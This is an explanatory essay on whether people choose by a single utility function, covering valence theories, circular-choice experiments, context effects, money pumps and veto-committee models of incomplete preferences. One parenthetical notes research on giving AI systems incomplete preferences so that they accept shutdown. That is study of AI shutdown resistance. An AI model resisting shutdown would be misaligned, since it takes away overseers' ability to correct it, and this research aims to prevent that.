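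For example, suppose that planning finds the better option 90% of the time, that habit finds it 70% of the time, and that the effort of planning is as bad as losing 1 unit of reward. If the better option is worth 10 units more than the other, planning gains 2 units more than habit on average, which justifies the effort. If the difference is only 3 units, planning gains only 0.6 units more, so habit is the better choice. Where planning is no more accurate than habit, raising the stakes shouldn't make anyone plan more. Sripada cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman that support this pattern. People relied more on planning when accuracy earned larger rewards, but not in tasks where planning didn't improve their accuracy. If they had planned more just because there was more to win, they would have done so in both kinds of task.

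Sripada treats rules like the priority heuristic similarly. People seem to learn from experience which shortcut suits which kind of problem, and they may pick a shortcut by its expected value even though the shortcut ignores the overall value of the options. Sripada concedes that this is an exception to the claim that people compare options by their overall value.

The concession matters more than it seems if we want to know whether the student has an exchange rate between marks and company. Suppose her planning system would give up at most two marks for a party, her habits would in effect give up six, and going to tonight's party would lose her four. She stays in when she is fresh enough to plan and goes out when she is tired. Even if her brain chose between the two systems by weighing their benefits and drawbacks perfectly on a single scale, that wouldn't guarantee a single scale for comparing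 evenings, because the number of marks she would give up for a party would depend on which system was in charge.

### Could any finding refute it?

The common currency view allows the currency to operate while we learn or while we decide, and between options or between systems, which raises the question of what evidence could count against it. Sripada answers that the view consists of specific hypotheses about mechanisms, each of which could be false. The view would be refuted in a particular area of life by strong evidence that people there follow rules of the form "in this situation, do that", or store only the order of the options and not how far apart they are. If all or most of the hypotheses failed, the whole view would be false.

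That is a reasonable answer about the parts. Kool and colleagues could have found that people simply plan more whenever more money is at stake, and Hayden and Niv's test with two small amounts of juice could still go either way. But "all or most" is a generous standard for the view as a whole. The claim that value plays some role, somewhere, in nearly every choice could survive almost any experiment. The bolder claim is that the student's brain puts a number on the essay and a number on the party and compares them as she decides, and Sripada's distinctions protect the modest claim much better than the bold one. (Sripada makes a further distinction to deal with preferences that change with the other options on offer, but those are better judged alongside the evidence from people's choices.)

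Both sides also rely on theories that may be replaced. Sripada acknowledges that some researchers explain habits and attention without reinforcement learning. "Predictive processing" theories treat the brain as a device for reducing errors in its predictions, and Sripada acknowledges that their advocates say they can explain choice without values, though whether their explanations tacitly rely on values is disputed.

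### Many proposals, one signal

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain's learning algorithms, proposes the boldest version of a common currency. In the introduction to the *Valence series* (2023), he gives the example of someone having the thought "I could open the window". If a brain signal he calls valence is positive, the thought stays and she may act on it. If valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this process to the way a bacterium swims, carrying on when things are going well and tumbling in a new direction when they aren't.

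In the second post, *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes calls valence "the ultimate currency for all normativity in the brain", where normativity covers everything to do with what we want or think we should do. In Spurrett's terms, valence would be a proximal currency. The signal gets its values from innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and from a learning process that predicts what value a new thought should have. Even a desire for justice would trace back to innate social drives. Byrnes allows for other learning systems with their own rewards, such as for controlling the details of movement, but thinks only one system evaluates whether something is a good idea for the person overall.

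According to Byrnes, it should feel "almost tautological" that we do things exactly when their valence is positive. On this view, someone who reluctantly does her tax return must have found the thought of getting it over with attractive enough. The theory would be empty if that were all of it, but Byrnes also makes the falsifiable claim that one signal, carried by real neurons, keeps some thoughts and discards others. Byrnes supports this claim mainly by arguing about how a brain's learning algorithms would have to work. The scans and recordings are consistent with it but don't establish it.

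In Byrnes's theory, subagents can influence a decision, but none of them makes it. Sotala's bids would become parts of a thought, each raising or lowering its valence. Byrnes suggests that the brain's estimate of a thought's valence is roughly a weighted sum over its parts. If seeing friends contributes 4 to the thought of the party, the noise −1 and the walk home −1, the thought has a valence of 2. A subagent could win by proposing an attractive thought, or by attaching something unpleasant to a rival's.

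However, the valence belongs to the thought of an option, not to the option itself. In Byrnes's example, going to the gym is attractive as a way to keep a New Year's resolution and unattractive as a trip to somewhere loud, cold and smelly. Similarly, a smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette when she thinks of its taste, but not when she thinks of herself as somebody who still smokes. Although all her thoughts go through one signal, she can waver all evening because subagents can compete over how she thinks about the cigarette.

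Keeping or discarding one thought at a time is also different from comparing two options. If the essay has a valence of 2 and the party 3, both are positive, so on the simplest reading of the theory the student may act on whichever occurs to her first. She would have a single scale but wouldn't reliably choose the higher option on it. Ballesta and colleagues consider their results hard to reconcile with theories that treat a choice between two options as separate decisions to accept or reject each one, because interfering with the first offer should then have had an effect too. The monkeys' task was much simpler than planning an evening, so this is only weak evidence against Byrnes's theory.

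The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives valence a similar but narrower role. In *On Valence* (2023), he describes an increasingly common view among scientists that valence underlies intuitive decisions, which we make by imagining each option and noticing how good or bad it seems. He prefers to call it a common scale rather than a common currency. Good and bad feelings depend on largely separate networks in the brain, so they don't lie along one line with a zero in the middle, but we can still weigh one against the other. The pleasure of the party can outweigh the dread of an unfinished essay even if different neurons register the two.

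Carruthers argues that valence represents how good or bad something is. On another theory, it is an order about the experience it belongs to, either "more of this!" or "less of this!". One of his arguments is that people can't help looking at a gruesome accident. If their horror were an order to have less of the experience, they should look away at once, whereas it makes sense to pay attention to something very bad. This matters for subagents because parts that report how good or bad things are can be mistaken, and the student can correct them, whereas parts that issued orders could only try to overpower one another.

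*Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026), an abstract for a philosophy and psychology conference, argues that the pleasant or unpleasant character of experience is distinct from the abstract value that the brain uses to compare options. Part of its evidence is that most neural responses to the pleasantness of a taste are not shared with responses to the pleasantness of a sight. If that is right, brain areas that deal with both senses may still contain several local scales, and a common currency would require a further step to convert between them.

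Carruthers also allows that some parts of the mind can prompt action without first comparing options on the scale. When someone meets a bear, the appraisal that makes the sight of it feel bad also prepares her to run or freeze, and it does this directly rather than through the bad feeling. She can hold back the urge, but doing so usually feels effortful and therefore unpleasant, so the urge can still end up with a weight on the scale.

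## Do people's choices reveal a single scale?

A brain could compare everything on one scale and still make choices that fit no fixed ranking, for example if a friend's phone call changes the score it gives to going to a party. So we also need to know what people choose. The clearest evidence against a utility function would be circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, because no set of numbers can fit them.

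### Three marriage partners

The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that circular preferences make utility theory a poor guide to many economic decisions, even as an approximation. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes the experiment behind this claim. May asked 62 college students to choose among three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time and on separate occasions, and didn't let them answer that they liked both equally.

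| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | X | Y | Z |
| Beauty | Y | Z | X |
| Wealth | Z | X | Y |

Seventeen students, or 27%, chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. May thought they had picked whichever partner was better on two of the three qualities.

All 17 of May's circles ran in the direction that majority voting among the qualities predicts. If the 62 students had tossed a coin for each pair, about a quarter of them, or 16, would also have gone in a circle, but only about half of those circles would have run in that direction.

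Majority voting isn't the only explanation, though. Suppose each student thinks of just one quality for each question, and is equally likely to think of any of the three. X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, so the student chooses X two times in three. The same goes for Y over Z and for Z over X. The chance of making all three choices is (2/3)³, or 8/27, which would give about 18 circles among 62 students. The chance of the reverse circle is 1/27, which would give about two. That is close to May's result, whereas all 62 students would have chosen in a circle if they had all used majority voting. Yet each student in this example has a consistent ranking at every moment and only changes it between questions. The close match is partly luck, since nobody knows how often the real students thought of each quality.

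Some circles are probably mistakes. Moscati also describes a study by the sociologist Arnold Rose, who showed 74 students every pair from a list of 13 crimes and asked which was more serious. The students produced 341 circles, and 336 when Rose repeated the exercise two months later. But over 90% of the circles from the first session didn't recur in the second. Rose attributed these to carelessness and the rest to students being indifferent between the crimes.

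### The same circle, week after week

A circle that the same person repeats many times is harder to put down to carelessness. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce such circles with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
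| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as black sectors on a disc, so it was hard to tell neighbouring gambles apart by their chances. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and take the bigger prize, but to notice the difference in chances when the gambles were far apart and take the safer one. Anyone who does this prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

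Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. One of them chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Tversky counted people as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight had circular preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five.

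Another of the eight described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had imagined it. When asked whether it might lead to circular choices, the student said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." In a second experiment, with college applicants instead of gambles, one participant looked at a record of circular choices and said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But after Tversky explained the rule, the participant called it reasonable and admitted to having probably used it before.

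The circular preferences depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original set, but only six did when Tversky made the differences in chances larger.

### Can a person with good rankings look circular?

*Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, tells a story about a doctoral student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. Two thirds of the time she picks the alumni centre over the library, two thirds of the time the library over the coffee shop, and two thirds of the time the coffee shop over the alumni centre. By Tversky's standard her preferences are circular, but she has a ranking every day, and the circle appears only when the student combines her choices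 from different days.

We can test for this kind of explanation. If somebody always has some ranking, however often it changes, then whenever they rank A above B and B above C, they also rank A above C. It follows that the proportions of their choices, written P, must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Another adviser in the story makes the same three choices 90%, 90% and 70% of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce these percentages, even though they look more orderly, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is more than 1.

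The student in Tversky's experiment who preferred e to a so strongly chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But each figure comes from only 20 choices, so someone whose true proportions obey the limit will sometimes exceed it. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all of this student's choices together, chance could easily explain the misfit (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight students departed significantly from the limits, and Tversky had picked all eight because their choices seemed circular.

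Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 other sets of data, including May's. Four broke the limits significantly, fewer than the about five expected by chance. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 undergraduates, without screening them first, and added two more sets of gambles, one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only two of the resulting 54 sets of choices broke the limits significantly, both from the same person.

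This is good evidence that stable circular preferences are uncommon, at least for choices like these. It isn't conclusive. The 107 data sets pool the choices of different people, which can hide a few individuals who go in circles. Regenwetter and colleagues also accept that some mixture of circular preferences might fit their data. And experimenters can still find circles if they choose the options well. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

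- A pays £2, £4 or £9
- B pays £1, £6 or £8
- C pays £3, £5 or £7

Suppose three lotteries, A, B and C, each have three equally likely payoffs that average £5. The payoffs can be set so that A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five of nine, and C pays more than A in five of nine. Anyone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries inspired by this paradox and found that such cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive preferences.

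The reanalysis also gives only limited support to the single scale. We can assign the adviser one utility function only if we know where she has been teaching and include the walk in the description of each option. Her choices would still pass the test if her ranking changed from day to day in ways that nothing we could observe predicted. Passing the test would therefore show that she had a scale each day, but not that she had the same one all term.

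### A flat that nobody wants

Choices can also conflict with a fixed scale without forming a cycle. Suppose the student is looking for a flat. Flat A is 10 minutes from the university and costs £900 a month, while flat B is 30 minutes away and costs £700. She can't decide. Then the agent shows her flat C, which is 15 minutes away and costs £950. C is both further away and more expensive than A, so she would never take it. But adding an option like C tends to make people favour the option that is clearly better than it, in this case A. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

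Suppose she already knows the local market, so C teaches her nothing about rents. If each flat had a fixed value for her, C couldn't change whether A was worth more than B. But C can change how A compares with B if she goes by ranks. Suppose she ranks the flats on distance and on rent, then adds each flat's two ranks and picks the lowest total. Flat D is 35 minutes away and costs £750, so it is worse than B on both.

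| Flats on offer | Total for A | Total for B | Total for the extra flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 | – |
| A, B and C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A, B and D | 4 | 3 | 5 |

If the agent also shows her C, B falls to third on distance, so she takes A. If the agent shows her D instead, A falls to third on rent, so she takes B.

### Values that cover only some choices

Walasek and Brown argue that such effects are puzzling only if we assume a common currency. In their view, people compare options by a "covering value", a term they take from Chang, which serves as a common currency in a particular context. There are many covering values and no universal one for comparing them.

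Walasek and Brown's main example is a university choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has an h-index of 62 and an average teaching rating of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. (An h-index of 40 means that 40 of a researcher's papers have at least 40 citations each.) If only research matters, the university should hire A, and if only teaching matters, it should hire B. But suppose the selectors have been told that both matter. Walasek and Brown deny that there is any higher value, such as "academic quality", by which the selectors could judge whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. If they consider only these two candidates, the selectors have to decide on research alone or teaching alone.

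Trade-offs are still possible within a single covering value. Suppose a given improvement in extraversion raises a candidate's teaching by 0.7 units, and an equal improvement in conscientiousness raises it by 0.4. Selectors who want a good teacher can then accept a less outgoing candidate who is conscientious enough to make up for it. Selectors who want a good researcher need different weights for the same two traits. Most models of choice have only one set of weights, which on this view isn't enough when more than one covering value matters.

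Walasek and Brown conclude that people have to rely on ranks and simple rules. If selectors can never weigh a lead in research against a lead in teaching, the size of either lead doesn't help them, and they only need to know who is ahead. They can decide by one value alone or count the values on which each candidate wins. Counting can produce circular preferences, as with May's marriage partners, and Arrow's theorem rules out a perfectly consistent alternative that uses only ranks. So Walasek and Brown think people without a universal covering value are bound to be inconsistent at times.

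The claim that people have gaps in their preferences is more surprising because it concerns everyday choices between things like cameras, flats and jobs, rather than sacred values. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which people chose between flats that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. When participants could say they were unable to compare two flats, they did so almost 20% of the time, mostly in cases where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. This supports the claim, though someone who says "I can't compare these" may only mean that she hasn't worked out the answer.

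Walasek and Brown also cite a finding that the amount people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. This is weaker evidence, because even on a single scale a pound could matter less to someone with more money.

### Are the trade-offs really impossible?

The psychologist Jonathan Baron gives an example in favor of a single scale. A pregnant woman has a dangerous brain infection, and the treatment would raise her chance of a miscarriage by one in 100,000. She would accept it without hesitation, so she can apparently weigh her own health against the risk to her pregnancy. Walasek and Brown reply that a simple rule, such as ignoring any risk below a certain threshold, could produce the same decision.

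We could find out by varying both the danger of the infection and the risk of the cure. If she would accept a risk of one in 1,000 to cure a deadly infection but only one in a million to cure a mild one, her threshold depends on how much she gains, so it is in effect an exchange rate between risk and benefit.

The job candidates raise the same problem. Suppose that A's h-index is 62 and B's is 61, but B's teaching rating is 9 and A's is 4. Few selectors would choose A, even if they cared mainly about research. They might be following Tversky's rule and ignoring small differences in research. But then, given a series of candidates, each slightly behind the next in research and well ahead in teaching, they could prefer each candidate to the next and yet prefer the last to the first. Or they might be weighing A's lead in research against B's lead in teaching after all.

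Walasek and Brown also need to explain how people choose a covering value when several are relevant. Rules such as the priority heuristic start with the most important feature, but Walasek and Brown accept that ranking features by importance would require the higher scale they reject. They say only that the order must come from somewhere else. The situation or the person's state often supplies it, as when thirst makes someone choose sorbet over chips. But if the selectors turn to teaching because the gap in teaching is so large, the sizes of the gaps do influence the decision after all.

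They predict that context effects should disappear once an experimenter tells people which feature matters, such as the battery life of a phone. They are probably right, but that wouldn't be evidence for their theory, because if only battery life counts, nobody has to make a trade-off, whether or not people have a common currency.

### A scale that gives different readings

Sripada accepts that no consistent utility function can fit context effects, but denies that these effects are evidence against a common currency in the brain. The brain has to gather information before it can place each option on the scale, and the other options can affect what it gathers.

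In Sripada's example, which also involves job candidates, A has a good personality and a poor work ethic, B is the opposite, and employers are evenly divided between them. Adding a third candidate, S, who closely resembles A, tends to take votes from A and leave B's share much as it was. If 100 employers split 50–50 before, 50 might now choose B, 25 A and 25 S. Among those who choose A or B, B now leads by two to one. Psychologists call this the similarity effect.

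Multi-attribute decision field theory, a mathematical model of choice, explains it by attention. At each moment, the employer focuses on one quality and compares the candidates on it. Each comparison raises or lowers a running total for each candidate, with some random noise, and the employer chooses the first candidate whose total reaches a threshold. Employers who happen to focus mostly on work ethic choose B. When they focus mostly on personality, A and S are both far ahead of B, and noise decides between them. So A and S split the choices that used to go to A alone.

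In this model, the running totals are a common currency because leads in work ethic and personality both count towards them. Sripada therefore no longer claims that people's choices fit one scale, only that their brains use one. This is enough to block Walasek and Brown's argument that context effects show there is no inner scale. It doesn't show that there is one, because employers who chose by whichever quality came to mind could produce the same 50–25–25 split if they sometimes confused A with S.

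The two accounts differ on whether the size of a lead matters. Suppose B's work ethic goes from good to outstanding, and employers pay no more attention to work ethic than before. If leads add up, employers should choose B more often, because a short time spent considering work ethic can now outweigh a longer time spent considering personality. If employers choose by one quality at a time and consider only who is ahead, they should choose B as often as before.

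### Twenty-five budgets

Economists can measure how far a person's choices are from fitting a utility function. Choi, Kariv and colleagues did this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014) with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided a budget between two accounts, and the exchange rate between points in the two accounts varied from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts at random, and the participant received €0.25 for every point in that account.

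Suppose the participant has 100 tokens in each round. In the first round, a red point costs one token and a blue point costs two, and she buys 20 red points and 40 blue. In the second, the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 red and 20 blue. Each time, she could have bought the other round's combination for 80 tokens and spent the remaining 20 on more points. No utility function that always values extra points can fit both choices.

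The usual consistency score is the largest fraction of every budget we could keep without any such contradiction. Here it is 0.8, because with only 80 tokens neither choice would show that she strictly preferred one combination to the other. Somebody whose choices fit a utility function perfectly scores 1. The average in the Dutch experiment was about 0.88, so many people were close to consistent, though few economists would call a 12% cut trivial. Choi and colleagues found that younger, richer and better educated people scored higher. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education.

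These results show that ordinary people can choose fairly consistently, but they come from an easy case. Both accounts held money, so the participants never had to compare money with company or rest. Walasek and Brown could say that a single covering value was enough, and they also exclude gambles from their claim. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone compared values, because somebody who always bought equal numbers of red and blue points would score a perfect 1 without weighing anything up.

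### Could subagents leave a trace in choices?

The student's three subagents, Marks, Company and Rest, vote by majority for the essay over sleep, sleep over the party, and the party over the essay. The pattern we would see in her choices depends on how the subagents share control.

If they take turns, each in charge on a third of the evenings, she makes each of these three choices two thirds of the time. These proportions match the adviser's, so her choices pass Regenwetter and colleagues' test. But the adviser produced them with three classrooms and no subagents, so we can't tell from her choices alone whether different parts of the student are in charge on different evenings or whether she is one agent whose mood changes.

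If the subagents vote every evening, she makes each of those three choices every time. The sum in the test is then 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which exceeds the limit by as much as possible. Reliable circles are rare, which is evidence against subagents that regularly settle their conflicts by majority vote, at least when their rankings are stable and opposed in this way.

If the subagents' bids add up, as Sotala suggests, the result depends on how each bid grows with what is at stake. Suppose the student can leave a party at ten, eleven or midnight. Company bids 5 for every extra hour. Rest loses 2 units for every hour of sleep she misses, but its bid is the square of the loss, so it bids 4 against one extra hour and 16 against two. Eleven beats ten by 5 to 4, and midnight beats eleven by 5 to 4, but ten beats midnight by 16 to 10. Tversky proved that when people add up advantages in this way on three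 or more qualities, their choices are certain to be transitive only if each advantage counts in strict proportion to its size. So a mind in which bids add up may have no utility function, even if all the bids are in the same units. If each bid grows in proportion to what is at stake, the student chooses exactly as a single agent with one utility function would, and no one could detect the subagents from her choices.

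Context effects don't reveal subagents either. Walasek and Brown describe a model by Bergner, Oppenheimer and Detre (2019) in which a person forms several rankings based on different goals and combines them by voting. With suitable voting rules, the model produces the attraction and similarity effects and a tendency to favour compromises. But shifting attention can also explain the similarity effect without separate voters. The rankings in the voting model also come from utilities, so even this model relies on a common currency.

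Better evidence would come from experiments that change one possible cause at a time. If making the student hungry shifts her choices predictably, her state was responsible. If changing the order in which she reads about two flats changes which one she takes, attention was probably responsible. Separate subagents would become a more useful explanation if her choices fell into a few distinct patterns, each with its own steady exchange rates, and the same patterns also appeared when she chose how to spend her evenings.

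## Does a person without a single utility function lose by it?

It might not matter to the student that her choices fit no single utility function. She could trade company against marks at one rate on Monday and another on Thursday, or never manage to rank the two, and still have a pleasant term. The standard argument that she would lose something is called the money pump.

Suppose a person has a ticket to a play. She prefers a film to the play, a concert to the film, and the play to the concert, and she would pay £1 each time to swap for the one she prefers. A trader swaps her play ticket for the film ticket, then the film ticket for the concert ticket, then the concert ticket for the play ticket, and charges her £1 each time. She now has the ticket she started with and £3 less, and if her preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat the swaps.

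Real people would probably notice what was happening after a round or two of trades. But the student can stop the pump only by refusing a swap that she prefers to make, so she can't keep acting on all three of her preferences. She would lose just as much without a trader if she spent £1 on a bus fare each time she changed her mind about where to go.

Incomplete preferences are different because they needn't contain a loop. If she can't rank the play and the concert, she may keep whichever ticket she has and refuse to swap it for the other, in which case the trader earns nothing.

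She is less safe if she swaps whenever she can't rank two options. Suppose her play ticket comes with a voucher for a free drink. She can't rank it against a concert ticket, so she swaps. The trader then offers her a play ticket without a voucher. She can't rank that against the concert ticket either, so she swaps again. She has now lost the free drink and gained nothing in return.

Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this kind. Unlike the circular pump, it works only if the student happens to choose badly, because her preferences also allow her to keep what she has. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls an agent "unexploitable" if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and "opportunistic" if it also avoids the losses that its preferences merely permit. A student whose preferences have gaps but no loops can't be forced into a loss when she knows what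 each swap will lead to. Whether she is opportunistic depends on what she does when her preferences leave a choice open.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents on LessWrong, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that an agent with gaps in its preferences behaves like a committee whose members must all agree to any change. Wentworth's example is an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. If it has only one of those two toppings, it won't swap it for the other.

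Two committee members would produce exactly this behaviour. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. If we write the pepperoni lover's score first, the pizzas come out as

cheese (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), both (1, 1).

The committee accepts a swap only if it lowers neither member's score. It will therefore trade cheese for anything, and either single topping for both. The pepperoni lover vetoes trading pepperoni for mushroom because it would lower their score by a point, and the mushroom lover vetoes the reverse.

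We could also try a single list of numbers, such as 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. It never contradicts the agent's preferences, but it puts mushroom above pepperoni for no reason, and the opposite order would fit equally well. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function and objects that it treats a settled refusal to swap as a preference we haven't discovered yet.

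According to Wentworth, a veto committee can represent any preferences without loops. The smallest such committee has as many members as the order dimension of the preferences. A complete ranking needs one member, and the four pizzas need two. If we add olives, and the agent never gives up one topping to get another, the eight possible pizzas need three. A finite committee is always enough for a finite number of options, but an infinite number may need an infinite committee.

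Vetoes also prevent circles like the one that Marks, Company and Rest produced by majority vote. If each had a veto, at least one of them would block any given swap. Nobody could pump money out of her, but she would be stuck with whatever she was already doing.

The committee model also covers preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston if he came from Washington, but Boston to New York if he came from Philadelphia. We can represent this by treating "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as two places, although they look the same to an observer. A financial market works similarly. Its members trade whenever a trade harms none of them, but they never vote to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions of wealth. Its prices can depend on who got rich along the way.

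Wentworth hypothesises from this that people behave roughly like a committee whose members each maximise their own utility. The mathematics gives this little support, because any preferences without loops can be represented by a committee, whatever mechanism produced them. In the same way, the student who ran her evenings by a checklist had a utility function without ever working out what anything was worth. And if we may count one option as two whenever a person's history affects their preference, we can remove any loop, for the same reason that every way of behaving maximises some utility function over complete histories.

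### Older theorems about gambles

Wentworth left chance out of the argument, but economists had studied incomplete preferences over gambles for decades. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of options. As *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) explains, Aumann's utilities work in one direction only. If the student prefers one gamble to another, it has the higher number, but a higher number doesn't mean that she prefers it. That is much the same as Wentworth's weak utility function. (Aumann's 1964 correction admits that one of the original theorems was false as it stood, and repairs it with stronger assumptions.)

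A one-way function can't show where the gaps are, but a set of functions can. Danan and colleagues state the central theorem, which they credit to Shapley and Baucells (1998) and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004). Take a finite set of outcomes and preferences that satisfy the usual axioms, with a slightly stronger version of continuity and without completeness. Then there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

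*p* is at least as good as *q* exactly when every *u* in *U* has at least as high an average under *p* as under *q*.

The preferences are complete only if a single function is enough. Any such set of functions also yields preferences that satisfy the axioms.

A coin toss between plain cheese and both toppings is worth 0.5 to each of the two pizza lovers. A guaranteed pepperoni pizza is worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, so the committee can't rank it against the toss. A toss between pepperoni and mushroom is also worth 0.5 to each, so the committee is indifferent between the two tosses. A set of functions can distinguish options that can't be ranked from options that are tied, which a single function can't do.

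Representing a person's preferences with a set of utility functions doesn't show what the functions stand for. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions economic cases in which the decision maker consists of several agents, each with its own utility function. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) points out that gaps in preferences may come from incomplete beliefs, incomplete tastes or both. A student who has never decided whether company should count 1 or 1.5 times as much as marks would also need a set of functions, though she might have no subagents.

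Harsanyi's theorem yields a single weighted sum partly because it assumes that the whole has complete preferences. Danan and colleagues note that without this assumption, the whole's preferences can even be limited to what all its parts accept, as in a veto committee.

### Two people and a pizza

In 2019, Wentworth thought such a committee needn't waste anything. Nate Soares disagreed, and Wentworth changed his mind. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells their conversation. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, and that a committee has an incentive to become an agent with one utility function.

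Their example is two friends, David and John, who have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Friend | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both friends like pepperoni better than mushroom. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza. One stall will swap mushroom for anchovy, and another will swap anchovy for pepperoni, but nobody will swap mushroom for pepperoni directly. John vetoes the first swap because he likes anchovy less than every topping except cheese. If they already had anchovy, David would veto the second. So they eat mushroom, although the two swaps would have got them pepperoni.

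They could avoid this by making a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Whether David should sign depends on how often each offer will come up. Suppose that on 20 of the next 100 evenings they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and on the other 80 they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes completely, David loses his favourite of the three toppings on 80 evenings and gains it on only 20.

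Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to draw lots when the friends sign. John always gives up his veto, but David has to give up his only if the draw goes against him. With these numbers, a one in four chance leaves the average number of anchovy evenings unchanged:

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 | 120 |
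| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 80 | 220 | 260 |
| David gives his up with a chance of 1 in 4 (average) | 0 | 80 | 20 | 280 | 140 |

Compared with keeping their vetoes, the lottery replaces 20 mushroom evenings with 20 pepperoni evenings on average, which suits both of them.

Once the friends have drawn lots, a single utility function fits their choices. If David loses the draw, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he wins, they still won't swap anchovy or pepperoni for the other, but they now rank both above mushroom, so the function can assign both the same utility.

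The trick works whenever the agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. The small-improvement test reveals this pattern, as when the student couldn't rank the essay against the party with or without a free taxi. Wentworth and Lorell show that where no such trio exists, a single utility function already fits. They conclude that only an agent with a utility function has nothing to gain from a further contract.

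The contract doesn't determine which utility function the friends end up with, though. David gains if his chance of losing the veto is below a half, and John gains if it is above an eighth. They have to bargain over the exact chance within that range, and the result then depends on the draw.

### Planning instead of bargaining

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the loss comes from the way David and John choose and not from the gaps in their preferences. They follow a short-sighted rule, which vetoes any swap that makes one of them worse off straight away. Anybody who could see both stalls would make the first swap in order to reach the second. (Thornley had a particular interest in this, having proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would accept being shut down. In the 2025 version, a system has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the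 same length of time, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to come close to this in small simulated worlds.)

Petersen turned this reply into a formal rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. In plain words, an agent may follow a plan if it passes two tests:

1. No plan now open to the agent is better. (A plan that merely ties with a beaten one fails too.)
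2. No plan that was open to the agent earlier was better.

We can apply the rule to the two stalls. The friends can keep the mushroom pizza, swap once and keep the anchovy, or swap twice and have pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom fails the first test because they both prefer pepperoni. Neither friend's veto rules out the other two plans, because the committee can't rank anchovy against pepperoni. So they make the first swap and can then stop or swap again. Either way they avoid the dominated result, and they still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

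The second test protects the student from losing her voucher. After she swaps the play for the concert, a play ticket without the voucher passes the first test, because she can't rank it against the concert. But it fails the second test, because it is worse than the play ticket with the voucher, which she could have kept. So she refuses it. The rule never requires her to choose something she likes less, because she reached this point by following a plan that was no worse than any other, and she can always continue with it.

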